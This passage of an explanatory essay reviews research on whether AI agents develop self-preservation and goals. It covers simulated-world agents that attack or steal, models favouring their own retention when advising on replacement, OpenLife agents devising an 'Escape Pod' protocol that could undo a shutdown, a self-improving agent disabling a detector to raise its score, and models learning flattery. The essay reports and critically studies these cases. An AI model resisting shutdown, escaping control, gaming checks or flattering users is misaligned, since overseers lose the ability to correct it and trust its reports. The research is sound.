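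More than one explanation can also be true. For example, a model could learn a habit by imitation, and further training could make it persistent. An agent with access to real tools could do the same damage for any of these reasons, but how to prevent it depends on the reason, because a clear instruction should correct a wrong guess but might not overcome a drive.

### What a few sentences can do to an agent

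Two earlier Japanese studies show how much of an agent's character can come from text alone. Both used versions of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023 that is far less capable than current ones.

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) put ten identical agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid for 100 steps. The agents started with no personality, memories or task. They could move, message others within five squares and update a written summary of their situation.

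The agents soon began to mention caves, hills and trees that did not exist, and nearby agents repeated these inventions. One agent suggested looking for a hidden treasure, and by step 100 that agent's summary described an alliance of ten agents formed to find the treasure. No person had given the group this goal, which apparently arose as the agents elaborated an adventure story.

The researchers also gave the agents the Myers-Briggs personality test before and after the run. Nine of the ten agents started as the same type, and by the end there were five types in the group. Even a few different answers could change an agent's type, because the initial answers were close to neutral on three of the test's four scales. All the agents still used the same model with the same weights, so their differences came from their names, positions, summaries and the messages they received.

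Messages between agents explain only part of the result. In a control condition without messages, agents developed fewer types, but the most common final type was the same as in the other conditions and different from the usual starting type. An agent's own growing summary can apparently change its answers even without messages from other agents.

In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2023) of Nagoya University used short personality descriptions as genes, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals". The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

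For each description, the researchers asked the model for its next move after each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. Together, the answers form a complete strategy. Thirty agents then played one another in games of 20 rounds, and those with higher average scores were more likely to have offspring. In 5% of births, the model rephrased the parent's description to make it slightly more cooperative or more selfish.

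Suzuki and Arita ran ten trials of 1,000 generations. In the one they describe in detail, the share of cooperative moves fell to about 20%, later climbed above 70%, dropped to about 10% and rose again near the end. Selfish descriptions could invade a cooperative population, and cooperative ones could return. They told the model in every prompt to maximise its own money, yet the personality description still changed how it played. Since a sentence about character can affect a model's behaviour despite an explicit goal, it is easier to believe that one sentence about a game could change GPT-4o's behaviour.

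Personality prompts still affect newer models. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites a study by Sakai and colleagues in which an agreeable personality led GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Results from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the two-agent test on 2026 models. The closest comparison is Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a simulated town whose agents must earn energy to survive. The company ran five versions with ten agents each and prohibited theft and violence in all of them. The figures come from one representative run of each version.

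| Model behind the agents | Crimes recorded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten still alive on day 16 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All dead within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Collapsed after about 4 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes still rising after 15 days |
| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven agents died |

The GPT-5 Mini agents died because they failed to take the actions that would have kept them alive. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every model trained on human text has a strong survival instinct, though the agents may have lacked the skill to survive. Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town, so their good behaviour in the all-Claude town depended partly on their neighbours.

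In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 agents running on an older Claude model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a small world with food. These agents also attacked, between 19 and 85 times per run. Hunger does not seem to explain the attacks, which made up about 12% of actions when survival was easiest and about 9% when it was hardest. The agents made no attacks in a version where they competed to reproduce, but that version also had a different grid, new actions and a shorter time limit. Most settings had only one run.

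Many tests make the threat prominent. Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) can see how much energy and lifespan they have left, and some take energy from others. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a model manages a company's financial records and is threatened with dismissal if losses continue. Such tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but they don't show whether the model is guessing what the prompt calls for. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the goal's importance.

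*Alignment Pretraining* provides the best evidence so far that what a model reads about AI during training affects how it behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI, then asked each to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in situations such as self-preservation or shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. Removing most writing about AI from the training text lowered this to 31%, and adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

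The added documents described situations like those in the questions, but the improvement also appeared on questions without matching documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect on questions with matching documents and none on the others. The study supports the view that models learn from their training text how an AI is expected to behave. It did not test stories about hungry creatures, and its models only had to choose between two written answers, which is easier than acting over many steps.

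Some evidence points the other way. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model advises whether to replace one AI system with another. The model plays the current system in one version and the proposed replacement in the other, with the same facts in both. Most of the instruction-tuned models favoured whichever system they were playing more than 40% of the time. The models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek 3.2. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2% better. A drive for self-preservation would produce this bias, but a model playing the part of a threatened employee might give the same advice.

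*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating means that some evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses, not that the danger is unlikely. The Sugarscape result is also evidence with serious weaknesses. Imitation and guessing explain its sensitivity to wording more easily than a general drive for self-preservation does, but the experiment doesn't rule out such a drive.

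### How to tell the explanations apart

A better experiment would keep the two-agent world and change one thing at a time. The explanations predict different results:

| Change | Drive | Imitation | Guessing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules but describe them without hunger, death or killing | Attacks continue if the model understands that its run will end | Attacks fall | Attacks continue if it still looks like a contest |
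| State that the researchers do not mind how long the agent lasts | Attacks continue | Attacks mostly continue | Attacks largely stop |
| Ask the model to choose for another agent in the same position | Attacks fall | Little change | Little change |

Only the pattern across all three rows could settle the matter. Each condition would need far more than six trials. About 100 would usually be enough to detect a fall in the attack rate from 50% to 30%. The researchers would also need to check that the models understood the reworded rules, since confusion alone might make an agent stop attacking.

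Researchers could also change the training text, as Tice and colleagues did. If models trained on fewer survival stories attacked less, the stories would be part of the cause, but that result would not show whether the models had learned a drive or a habit of imitation from them.

Researchers can make such comparisons in a small closed world because they can change one sentence and run everything again. That is much harder in the open setting of *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), where language-model agents have persistent memory and tools.

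## OpenLife and proposals for alignment by coexistence

OpenLife put language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks in the spring of 2026, with no assigned task and a budget they had to live on. Masumori and colleagues call it a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. They tentatively suggest that self-preserving agents may be safe to live with if their survival depends on people. Other researchers, several of them in Japan, have made related proposals for coexistence between people and AI.

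### How an OpenLife agent works

A language model retains nothing between sessions, so an OpenLife agent stores any lasting information in files outside the model. OpenLife builds on the OpenClaw agent software, which runs the model on a schedule. At the start of each session, the software loads text files that describe how the agent should act (POLICY) and who it is (SOUL and IDENTITY). The agent can rewrite these files, and the next session loads the revised versions.

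The agent's memory is a graph of short statements joined by links. A language model uses the meaning of two statements to judge whether they are related, how, and how strongly. Many other memory graphs instead strengthen links between things that often occur together, so they can miss the connection between, say, a submission and its later rejection. After about ten weeks, the main part of the first agent's memory had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links, including a cluster labelled "Monetization Dead Ends".

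In a test with 12 questions, answers drawn from the graph scored 2.53 out of 3 for relevance, against 2.36 for a method that gave the model an index of the whole memory. Twelve questions are too few to tell whether that difference is real, but the graph used 721 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, compared with 20,226 for the index.

OpenLife uses written reviews instead of a reward function. A language model reviews the agent's actions and their results, and another process revises POLICY when the same lesson recurs. Masumori and colleagues avoid a single score because it would bring back a fixed objective, which an open world lacks.

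Each call to the model costs money, and an agent that runs out of money counts as dead. The agents are precarious only in a weak sense, because the researchers wrote this rule and could waive it.

### Twelve weeks online

Of the six agents, sami and uro ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the agent called me on GPT-5.4. The sixth, nyx, ran on Gemma 4, a much smaller model on a local machine. The agents wrote essays, composed more than a thousand pieces of music and built their own websites, none of which the researchers had assigned.

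Early on, the software woke the first agent every five minutes. The agent spent most of its daily budget waking up at night, reading its own diary and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its SOUL file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

The internet was often hostile to the agents. Platforms blocked their attempts to earn money, and liv ran a command with an access key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. The agents then began to record how much they trusted each contact. They also devised a way for an agent to prove that it was not a person passing off a model's output as its own. The agent had to pass an authentication gateway unaided, show a continuous record of running on its own budget, and provide signatures from established agents.

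Masumori and colleagues classified about 10,500 messages on the chat service Discord. A message counted as a reaction if someone had posted in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. Almost all the early messages were reactions, but the spontaneous share rose steeply from late April and then stayed high.

The measure is rough because an agent just woken by a timer can still count as spontaneous. The number of messages also fell after 9 May, and in a quieter channel more messages pass the 15-minute test even if the agents behave as before. The drop could help explain why the share stayed high, but not why it rose.

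The agents also grew more distinct in their self-directed writing. Masumori and colleagues converted each agent's writing into vectors and measured how well the six sets separated. Separation rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. The agents remained hard to tell apart in conversation, but they had different roles on Discord. The others addressed sami most, liv addressed others most, and nyx stayed at the edge. These roles may have simple causes, since sami had been there longest and nyx had the smallest model.

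Around day 79, sami compiled some of its essays into a short book and put it on sale. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money an OpenLife agent had earned outside tasks set by the researchers. In a later blog post, *Embeddability*, the agent, writing as samiopenlife, counted 192 essays and one confirmed sale after 103 days of writing.

### What the humans supplied

The rise in spontaneous messages followed a change of instructions. OpenClaw's standard prompt described the agent as a personal assistant and told it "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April the researchers removed this clause and the agent's habit of staying silent when idle. They instead described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world", and relabelled the speakers in its records from Assistant and User to Self and Other.

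Unsurprisingly, a language model writes more on its own initiative after such a change. Masumori and colleagues think the change plausibly drove much of the shift, and acknowledge that they cannot separate emergence from reframing. The agents could also read about the project online. In its post on embeddability, sami uses the project's vocabulary to comment on a paper it had read that morning.

None of the agents earned enough to support itself. They started with a balance of $600, and from 9 May the researchers kept them alive with a basic income of $15 a day, three times what sami made from its one sale. The threat of death was meant to make survival matter, but the researchers had chosen not to carry it out.

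People also created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and added software while the experiment ran, often at the agents' request. Much of this was unavoidable because websites require phone numbers and proof that the user is human. Masumori and colleagues defend the changes as part of their method, since they wanted to discover what a persistent agent needs. That is a reasonable way to explore, but it makes it impossible to tell which part of the setup produced which behaviour.

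The models could competently solve problems they were given as tasks, but they were markedly worse at finding and solving the problems that would have kept them going. This counts against the idea that they have a strong latent survival drive. More capable models might do better.

The researchers saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, though they warn that this result, from six closely watched agents, does not guarantee safety. The agents developed an "Escape Pod" protocol that lets an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the others agree that its host machine has failed. The agents meant it as mutual aid, but they might mistake a deliberate shutdown for a hardware failure, so a working version might undo a shutdown that people intended.

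Spore.fun, which began earlier, in December 2024, did let its agents die. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, describe how each agent issued a cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X and used the proceeds to pay for computing. An agent whose token reached a valuation of $500,000 could produce offspring with slightly altered settings, and one that did not reach that valuation within a set period, such as 14 days, had to delete itself. Thirteen descendants were born over four generations, but by May 2025 only the original agent was alive. Trading bots had been buying up new agents' tokens as soon as they appeared, and the developers twice rewrote the launch procedure to protect the new agents, although agents were supposed to fend for themselves. Two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, came to disagree about human involvement with their offspring, which Adam rejected and Eve welcomed.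 Selection favoured whatever attracted speculators, some of whom probably lost money. The agents ran on secure hardware designed to prevent interference, but the developers kept a kill switch and X could still suspend the agents' accounts.

### Embeddability: safety through dependence

Masumori and colleagues propose redefining alignment as "embeddability" rather than obedience, a term they credit to a separate 2026 preprint by Masumori, *Autonomy, agency, and alignment through enabling relations across scales*. An embeddable agent can maintain itself in ways that are compatible with what people and other agents need to maintain themselves, whereas an obedient agent follows constraints that someone imposes on it.

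The proposed mechanism is dependence. An OpenLife agent needs money, platforms, human oversight and recognition from its peers, and it may lose them if it harms those who provide them. Its interest in surviving therefore gives it a reason to behave acceptably, even in situations that no rule covers. Developers would not have to suppress self-preservation if they could use it to encourage good behaviour. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) likewise argues that aiming for obedience is not enough.

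In sami's version of the idea, the test is "are you still here?" A weakness of this test is that the parasites in Tierra would have passed it. An agent can survive among people by deceiving them, or by harming those who have no power over its budget. It also has a reason to resist correction, since a shutdown ends it and a rewrite may end whatever it was trying to preserve. Dependence discourages resistance only while the agent expects to lose more by resisting than by giving in.

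Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out mathematically when dependence favours helpful behaviour. In their model, lineages of AI systems compete to replicate. An "aligned" copy uses some of its resources to help humans, while a "self-directed" one uses everything for its own replication. If humanity as a whole benefits and then supports every lineage equally, the helpful lineage has fewer resources left for replication and gains no more from the support than its rivals do. Helping can therefore spread only if it gives the helpful lineage an advantage that its rivals don't share.

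That advantage can come from shared failures. Copies in one lineage use the same weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable many of them at once. If people first restore the copies that have helped them, helping works like insurance. Suppose that in an ordinary period each helper leaves 1 copy and each self-directed system leaves 3, and that after a shared failure people restore all the helpers but only a tenth of the others. These made-up numbers give the following growth over one ordinary period and one failure:

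| Share of helpers in the lineage | Ordinary period | Shared failure | Growth over both | Growth if 70% of self-directed systems survive the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 0.73 | 1.17 | 1.46 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the original survival rates, the mixed lineage grows fastest, so selection favours a good deal of helping even if no copy intends to cooperate. If 70% of self-directed systems survive (last column), whether because they can repair themselves or because people restore them by mistake, a lineage with no helpers grows fastest and selection no longer favours helping.

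Lo and Zhao find two thresholds. If people are too poor at telling which AI systems help them, selection favours systems that don't help at all, even if those systems cannot restore themselves. If AI systems can restore themselves well enough compared with what people can do, selection favours systems that don't help even when people judge perfectly. People may also stop judging, because it takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even where some helping survives, it may not be enough to prevent human decline.

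The model gives some support to embeddability. In the model, AI systems that cannot restore themselves at all weaken as the human population shrinks, so they cannot drive humanity to extinction. But the support that AI systems receive has to depend on their behaviour, and OpenLife's basic income did not reward agents for helping anyone. The researchers' power to halt an agent came closer to the targeted response that the model requires. The agents' own projects, such as moving copies between hosts, would make them less dependent on people if they worked.

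OpenLife's agents did not reproduce, so the model does not describe them directly. An agent that can reason about its future might behave well before any selection takes place, to keep its support, or it might conclude that it should become independent first.

Lo and Zhao recommend building accurate evaluation and targeted support while people can still influence how AI evolves. They do not conclude that stricter control is the answer. In their model, penalties have to be strong enough to put self-direction at a disadvantage, but very strong penalties can make faking compliance or evading inspection more advantageous. Once the restrictions end, good behaviour that people no longer reward gradually disappears.

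### Norms that AI societies make for themselves

OpenLife's proof-of-life rules are a small example of agents making norms for one another. Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo and several colleagues want to study and guide this process in societies of far more capable AI. In *Emergent Machine Ethics*, Yamakawa and Endo (2025) argue that human supervision cannot keep pace with AI's abilities, that values fixed in advance will go out of date, and that nobody can control everything that arises when many AI systems interact.

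The last of these arguments is the most persuasive, because a developer can test one agent thoroughly and still not know what a thousand of them will do together. *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), from Kyoto University, Cross Labs and other institutions, similarly describes one-sided control as ill-suited to collective problems such as political polarisation.

Emergent Machine Ethics has three parts. The first uses game theory and simulations of many learning agents to find the conditions under which cooperative norms arise and last. The second would let AI systems and people evaluate one another's conduct, so that the number of evaluators grows with the number of AI systems. In the third, people use existing alignment methods to give AI systems their initial values and expect the systems to develop those values further.

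For the first part, Yamakawa and Endo rely on the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a few deviants cannot displace. Let *E*(*x*, *y*) be the payoff to an agent that follows strategy *x* among agents that follow *y*. A norm *N* is stable against a deviation *M* if:

*E*(*N*, *N*) > *E*(*M*, *N*)

For example, suppose agents that share computing time each earn 3 points, while a cheat earns 4 but loses 2 when the others punish it. The cheat ends up with 2 points, fewer than it would earn by sharing, so the norm of sharing is stable.

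The main objection is that the inequality contains only the agents' payoffs. The norm would be just as stable if the agents were sharing computing time they had taken from a hospital. Harm to people affects the payoffs only if people can reward or punish the agents, or if the agents already care about people. A well-ordered society of AIs could even be more dangerous than a disorderly one, because its members could act together.

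*Interactive Alignment* (2026) examines a case in which AI agents do have a norm that benefits people. In its model, an agent may share what it produces with humans, refuse to trade with agents that do not share, refuse to trade with agents that do not enforce sharing, and so on. An agent can drop the highest level in use without losing trade if no agent enforces that level. The paper proves that a population fails the paper's alignment requirement if no member has the highest level of enforcement the model allows. It recommends training agents to detect harmful behaviour and explain it to other agents, as well as to behave well themselves.

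Yamakawa and Endo accept that friendly norms are not inevitable and call the outcome a hope. They reply that their programme is meant to make it more likely through the initial values and human participation in mutual evaluation. They do not reject other methods. At a workshop in Singapore in January 2026, researchers who try to formally specify and verify ethical rules met others who study how such rules emerge. In their preface to the workshop's papers, Yamakawa, Slavkovik and Rzepka (2026) call for the two approaches to be used together. The organisers' *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* describes the study of how norms emerge as value-neutral. That part of the programme could therefore identify a stable norm without establishing that it is good.

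Yamakawa also replies that the research is preparation for failure. *proposing the post singularity symbiotic researches 2* assumes that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes, and looks for ways to improve people's chances in that case. If someone finds a way to keep control, the results may never be needed. This is a good reason to do the research, but a much weaker reason to give AI systems more autonomy now, which could cause the loss of control that the research prepares for. The stakes are clear from the *Life revolution scenario*, a proposal by Yamakawa and Matsuo in which people hand over the governance of technology to a society of AI agents. If that society's norms did not protect people, people would have few ways to change them.

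### Care as the driver of intelligence

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) examines how an agent's concern could come to include others. Its five authors include a Buddhist scholar, the artificial life researcher Olaf Witkowski and the biologist Michael Levin. The paper defines stress as the gap between a system's present state and its best state, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify stress and seek its relief.

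An agent's "cognitive light cone" is how far its goals can reach in space and time. A bacterium may manage the sugar around it. A dog probably cannot care about an event two months from now and a hundred miles away, while people pursue goals that extend beyond their own lifetimes.

Stress in this sense closely resembles the drive in homeostatic reinforcement learning. The proposal is to turn some of the agent's sensors outward, so that other beings' stress enters the same loop as its own. A simple formula can illustrate this, with *w* as the weight that the agent gives to others' stress. The agent would try to reduce:

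total stress = own stress + *w* · (sum of others' stress)

Suppose the agent's own stress is 2 and a person's is 30. If *w* is 0, the agent tries to reduce only its own 2 units. If *w* is 1, the total is 32, and helping the person becomes by far its most important task.

Doctor and colleagues find a precedent in the body. Many cells are joined by gap junctions, small channels that carry signals directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. A cell cannot distinguish its own signals from its neighbour's when they arrive this way, and an injury to one soon affects the other. The cells are as selfish as before, but they cooperate because the "self" they look after now includes their neighbours. When the connections fail, cells can go back to looking after only themselves, as in cancer.

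The paper's model for AI is the bodhisattva, a figure in Buddhism who vows to seek complete understanding for the benefit of all sentient beings. Such an agent would not treat itself as especially deserving. This offers an answer to the worry about survival, because an agent that gives its own continuation no special weight has less reason to resist correction. It might still resist if it expected to relieve a great deal of suffering by staying in operation and thought the people correcting it were wrong.

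An agent can also sense others' stress without trying to relieve it. With *w* = −1, the same agent would try to make the person's stress worse. Doctor and colleagues consider such a case in Māra, a Buddhist figure of evil who wants to keep all beings from awakening. They answer that Māra only wants to preserve the present state of suffering, which takes less intelligence than endlessly transforming that state. But a malicious agent can be dangerous without being as intelligent as a bodhisattva. The link between care and intelligence also follows largely from how the paper defines them, so it gives no assurance that an AI system with ordinary problem-solving ability will be kind.

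Even with a positive weight, measurement remains a problem. An agent could lower its reading of people's stress by sedating them, or by persuading them to want less. It would also have to decide what to do when relieving one person's stress adds to another's.

Levin shares some of these doubts. In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, published under the name mlevin77, he argues that human values differ too much for anyone to align AI with all of them. He also thinks that even simple systems can have motivations that their designers did not put there and do not know how to set. He is encouraged that the first major new ability his group found in Anthrobots, tiny living robots made from human cells, was healing. But he says nobody can guarantee that all such surprises will be good.

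The care-based work has led to two different recommendations about control. *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023) proposes that people treat technology as a partner and not merely a tool, with mutual respect as the default. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including Levin, want AI to support human flourishing while keeping the usual safety work. They point out that a system can obey every prohibition and still flatter its users or distract them. To keep AI from imposing its own idea of a good life, they want people and communities to choose which goals it should support, with the option of a system that simply follows instructions.

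## How the cases compare, and where AI training differs

Nine systems, from the simulated cell of 1974 to the OpenLife agents of 2026, came to act in ways an observer could describe as pursuing a goal. They differ in what shaped the behaviour, how much people supplied, and whether the system needed that behaviour to keep existing.

| System | What the outer process favoured | What the inner system came to do | What people supplied | Did its survival depend on what it did? |
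|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cell | Nothing: no search or training | Close its membrane after each break | Particles and reaction rules, including one that keeps spare links mobile | Yes |
| Lenia patterns | Matter near a target after 50 steps | Keep moving and regrow lost parts | The form of the physics, the targets and the obstacles | Yes |
| Networks that avoid stimulation | Nothing: a plasticity rule compared spike times | End a stimulus or stop responding to it | The wiring and the events that caused stimulation | No |
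| Controllers in a virtual Petri dish | Surviving until the moment of copying | Stay near food | Body, sensors and a clock that ran slowly near food | Yes |
| Animals with evolved rewards | Survival and reproduction | Seek food and, in some runs, effort, predators or pitfalls | The terms of the reward formula, the learning method and energy costs | Yes |
| Tierra's programs | Copying faster than the system deleted | Copy themselves, some by using a neighbour's code | The first replicator, the language and a limited memory | Yes |
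| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores on tests | Raise the score, once by disabling a detector | The tests, the archive and the language model | Partly: an agent had to run and edit code to stay in the archive |
| Language-model agents in a Sugarscape world | Predicting text, then acting as an assistant | Share, attack or do neither, depending on the model | The rules, the prompt and the trained model | Yes for the agent, no for the model |
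| OpenLife agents | The same | Write, compose and try to earn money | Prompts, tools, a budget and later a basic income | In name only |

Researchers mostly publish systems that do something interesting, so these nine are not a fair sample. Even so, three patterns stand out.

People supplied more of each goal than the phrase "goals nobody wrote down" suggests. In every row, the apparent goal can be traced to the physics, the wiring, the reward terms, the tests or the prompt. Developers can check these sources when a system pursues something unexpected.

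The behaviour also matched the outer standard only in circumstances that had affected selection or training. Food gathered at pitfalls, so approaching them helped the Okinawan animals, and selection made pitfalls attractive. Deleting the markers raised an agent's score as much as honesty would have, so the search kept the agent that deleted them.

Having something at stake, by contrast, was a poor predictor of how effectively a system pursued an outcome. The networks learned to avoid walls with nothing at stake, while the OpenLife agents lived on a budget and made only one outside sale between them. So even if non-living AI has no goals of its own, we can't use that to predict which AI systems will pursue an outcome persistently.

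### Evolution as a model of training

How far these findings apply to AI depends partly on whether evolution is a useful model of training, which is an older dispute. Much of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything, so the optimizer is the person who designed it.

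In machine learning, gradient descent is the base optimizer, and its base objective is usually the total reward or the prediction error. If it produces a network that runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and the objective of its search the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective, much as what the CoinRun agent pursued differed from its reward. Inner alignment means closing that gap, while outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the developers want.

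Like Langosco and colleagues, the paper illustrates the gap with evolution and people, who sometimes decide not to have children. It presents this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, as proof that such a gap can exist. A footnote adds that "we do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny".

Most of the nine systems are not mesa-optimizers. The 1974 cell, a Lenia pattern and a Tierra parasite do not search among possible behaviours. The Okinawan animals come closer, because each runs a learning algorithm that searches for behaviour with a high inherited reward. Artificial life therefore offers more evidence about unintended behaviour than about unintended planning.

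Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put much more weight on evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives the example of a squirrel that hoards nuts. A squirrel that did this to pass on its genes would need to understand winter, hunger and mating. Selection could produce an urge to hoard much more easily. Selection likewise linked pleasure to sweetness rather than nutrition, and sweetness stopped being a good sign of nutrition once people could make junk food.

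Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to settle on whatever mechanism most easily improves the measured behaviour. They think this has already happened with flattery. "Do what is helpful" and "do what makes the user approve" fit much of the same training data, and models have often learned the second. They conclude that a superintelligent AI would pursue something strange and that human extinction would be a side effect. The analogy supports the claim that unintended proxies are likely, but it does not establish how far the proxies would be from human interests or whether people could correct them in time.

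Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve in many fields and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who predict it often point to the rapid rise of human civilisation. Pope attributes that rise to a peculiarity of evolution: almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genes change.

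AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and then making one small change to the training code. Pope therefore sees no comparable wasted learning for AI to recover, and concludes that evolution should not count as evidence about AI progress at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. The objection is fair when applied to goals, because Pope's calculation explains a jump in ability but does little to explain how proxies arise.

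Others think evolution succeeded. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence enormously increased the number of humans, an excellent result in terms of fitness. This is true so far, but the success does not depend on people wanting it, and a developer would want more assurance.

### A genome and a set of weights

Pope makes the argument about goals in a longer post, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, which divides learning systems into three levels. The Okinawan animals fit the same scheme:

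| Level | Person | AI model | Okinawan animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning | Genome | Training code | Inherited reward weights and a fixed learning program |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights | Weights of its own network |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activations | Activations |

Evolution acts on the top row, while gradient descent acts directly on the middle row, which contains a system's learned values. People in the Stone Age and people today are therefore separate systems, each trained from the start in its own environment. Pope expects two such systems to differ more than a single trained system would change if it were moved to a new environment.

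Ice cream illustrates the difference. The genome builds circuits that reward sugar and fat, so a person who eats ice cream comes to want more of it. Without that reward, the taste would not develop. Pope advises developers to avoid rewarding bad actions, but admits that this is not easy, since modern training often uses learned reward models whose exact behaviour the developers do not know.

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, explains why a genome has so little control over values. The genome can connect a detector to nerve cells in the eye because those cells are in predictable places. It probably cannot specify a circuit that responds whenever a person thinks about death, because each brain learns that concept for itself and stores it somewhere the genome cannot predict. Turner put the chance that the genome accesses several such concepts at 3% in August 2022, but raised it to 30% in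 October 2024, after researchers found a way to steer what a network learns into chosen regions.

The two sides also disagree about how much learning during life shapes human beings. Steven Byrnes, replying to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), agrees with Pope that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to a school of psychology that gives learning during life a smaller role. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, likens a model's training to evolution because training and later use are separate phases, whereas humans learn as they live. What a model picks up during a conversation would then correspond to learning within a life.

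Pope's objection weakens the findings about evolved rewards more than any others. The animals that approached pitfalls had evolved a bad reward, and each newborn learned from it afresh, so they were not carrying a trained goal into a new environment. The findings still apply where developers search for reward functions, as in Habitats, or train a model to supply the reward. Shielding could occur there too, because a competent pretrained model may behave well for a while under a faulty reward model.

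The objection does not apply to CoinRun or Lenia. Gradient descent directly adjusted the agent's weights in CoinRun and the rules that made up the pattern's body in Lenia, so an unintended goal can arise without a genome.

### How much each step can teach

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress another difference. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the book's website, estimates that all the information natural selection accumulated about building humans had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases. At 2 bits per base, that is about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Selection also adds very little information in each generation. As a rough guide, choosing one individual out of *N* supplies log₂ *N* bits, so if one offspring in eight survives to breed, its whole life contributes at most 3 bits.

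A language model can get that much from a single token. If it gave the correct next token a probability of 1/8, its error is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A batch of a million such tokens contains 3 million bits of error, some of it unavoidable because text can't be predicted perfectly. The training program uses the batch to calculate a separate adjustment for every weight. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights.

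This weakens the artificial life findings that may depend on selection being slow or insensitive to small errors, such as the Okinawan animals' liking for poison and the decay of evaluation genes in Ackley and Littman's creatures. Gradient descent does not rely on chance mutations, and it can learn from rare examples, as it did from the few CoinRun levels with a randomly placed coin.

But more signal does not help if the data do not distinguish between two goals. When the coin is always at the far right, by the wall, even a million levels contain no information about whether the agent should aim for the coin or the wall.

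Yudkowsky and Soares think the larger signal increases the risk that a system will appear friendly without being so. Our ancestors had to look honest and friendly, and a small genome could not hold a complete guide to successful lying. Genes that made people care about honesty were a simpler solution. That solution is less necessary in gradient descent, which can store vast numbers of separate conversational patterns.

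Pope replies that gradient descent already has a strong bias towards simple solutions, and would not know whether to expect a neural network trained by gradient descent or one trained by evolution to be simpler. This does not fully answer the argument, which is about a genome that has to build a brain, not evolution acting on a network's weights. The disagreement depends on how simple it is for a large model to be honest compared with seeming honest, which neither side has measured.

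### Starting from human text

A newborn Okinawan animal starts with a random network, and Tierra's ancestor contained only instructions for copying itself. A language model, by contrast, learns many human concepts in pretraining before anyone trains it to act as an assistant.

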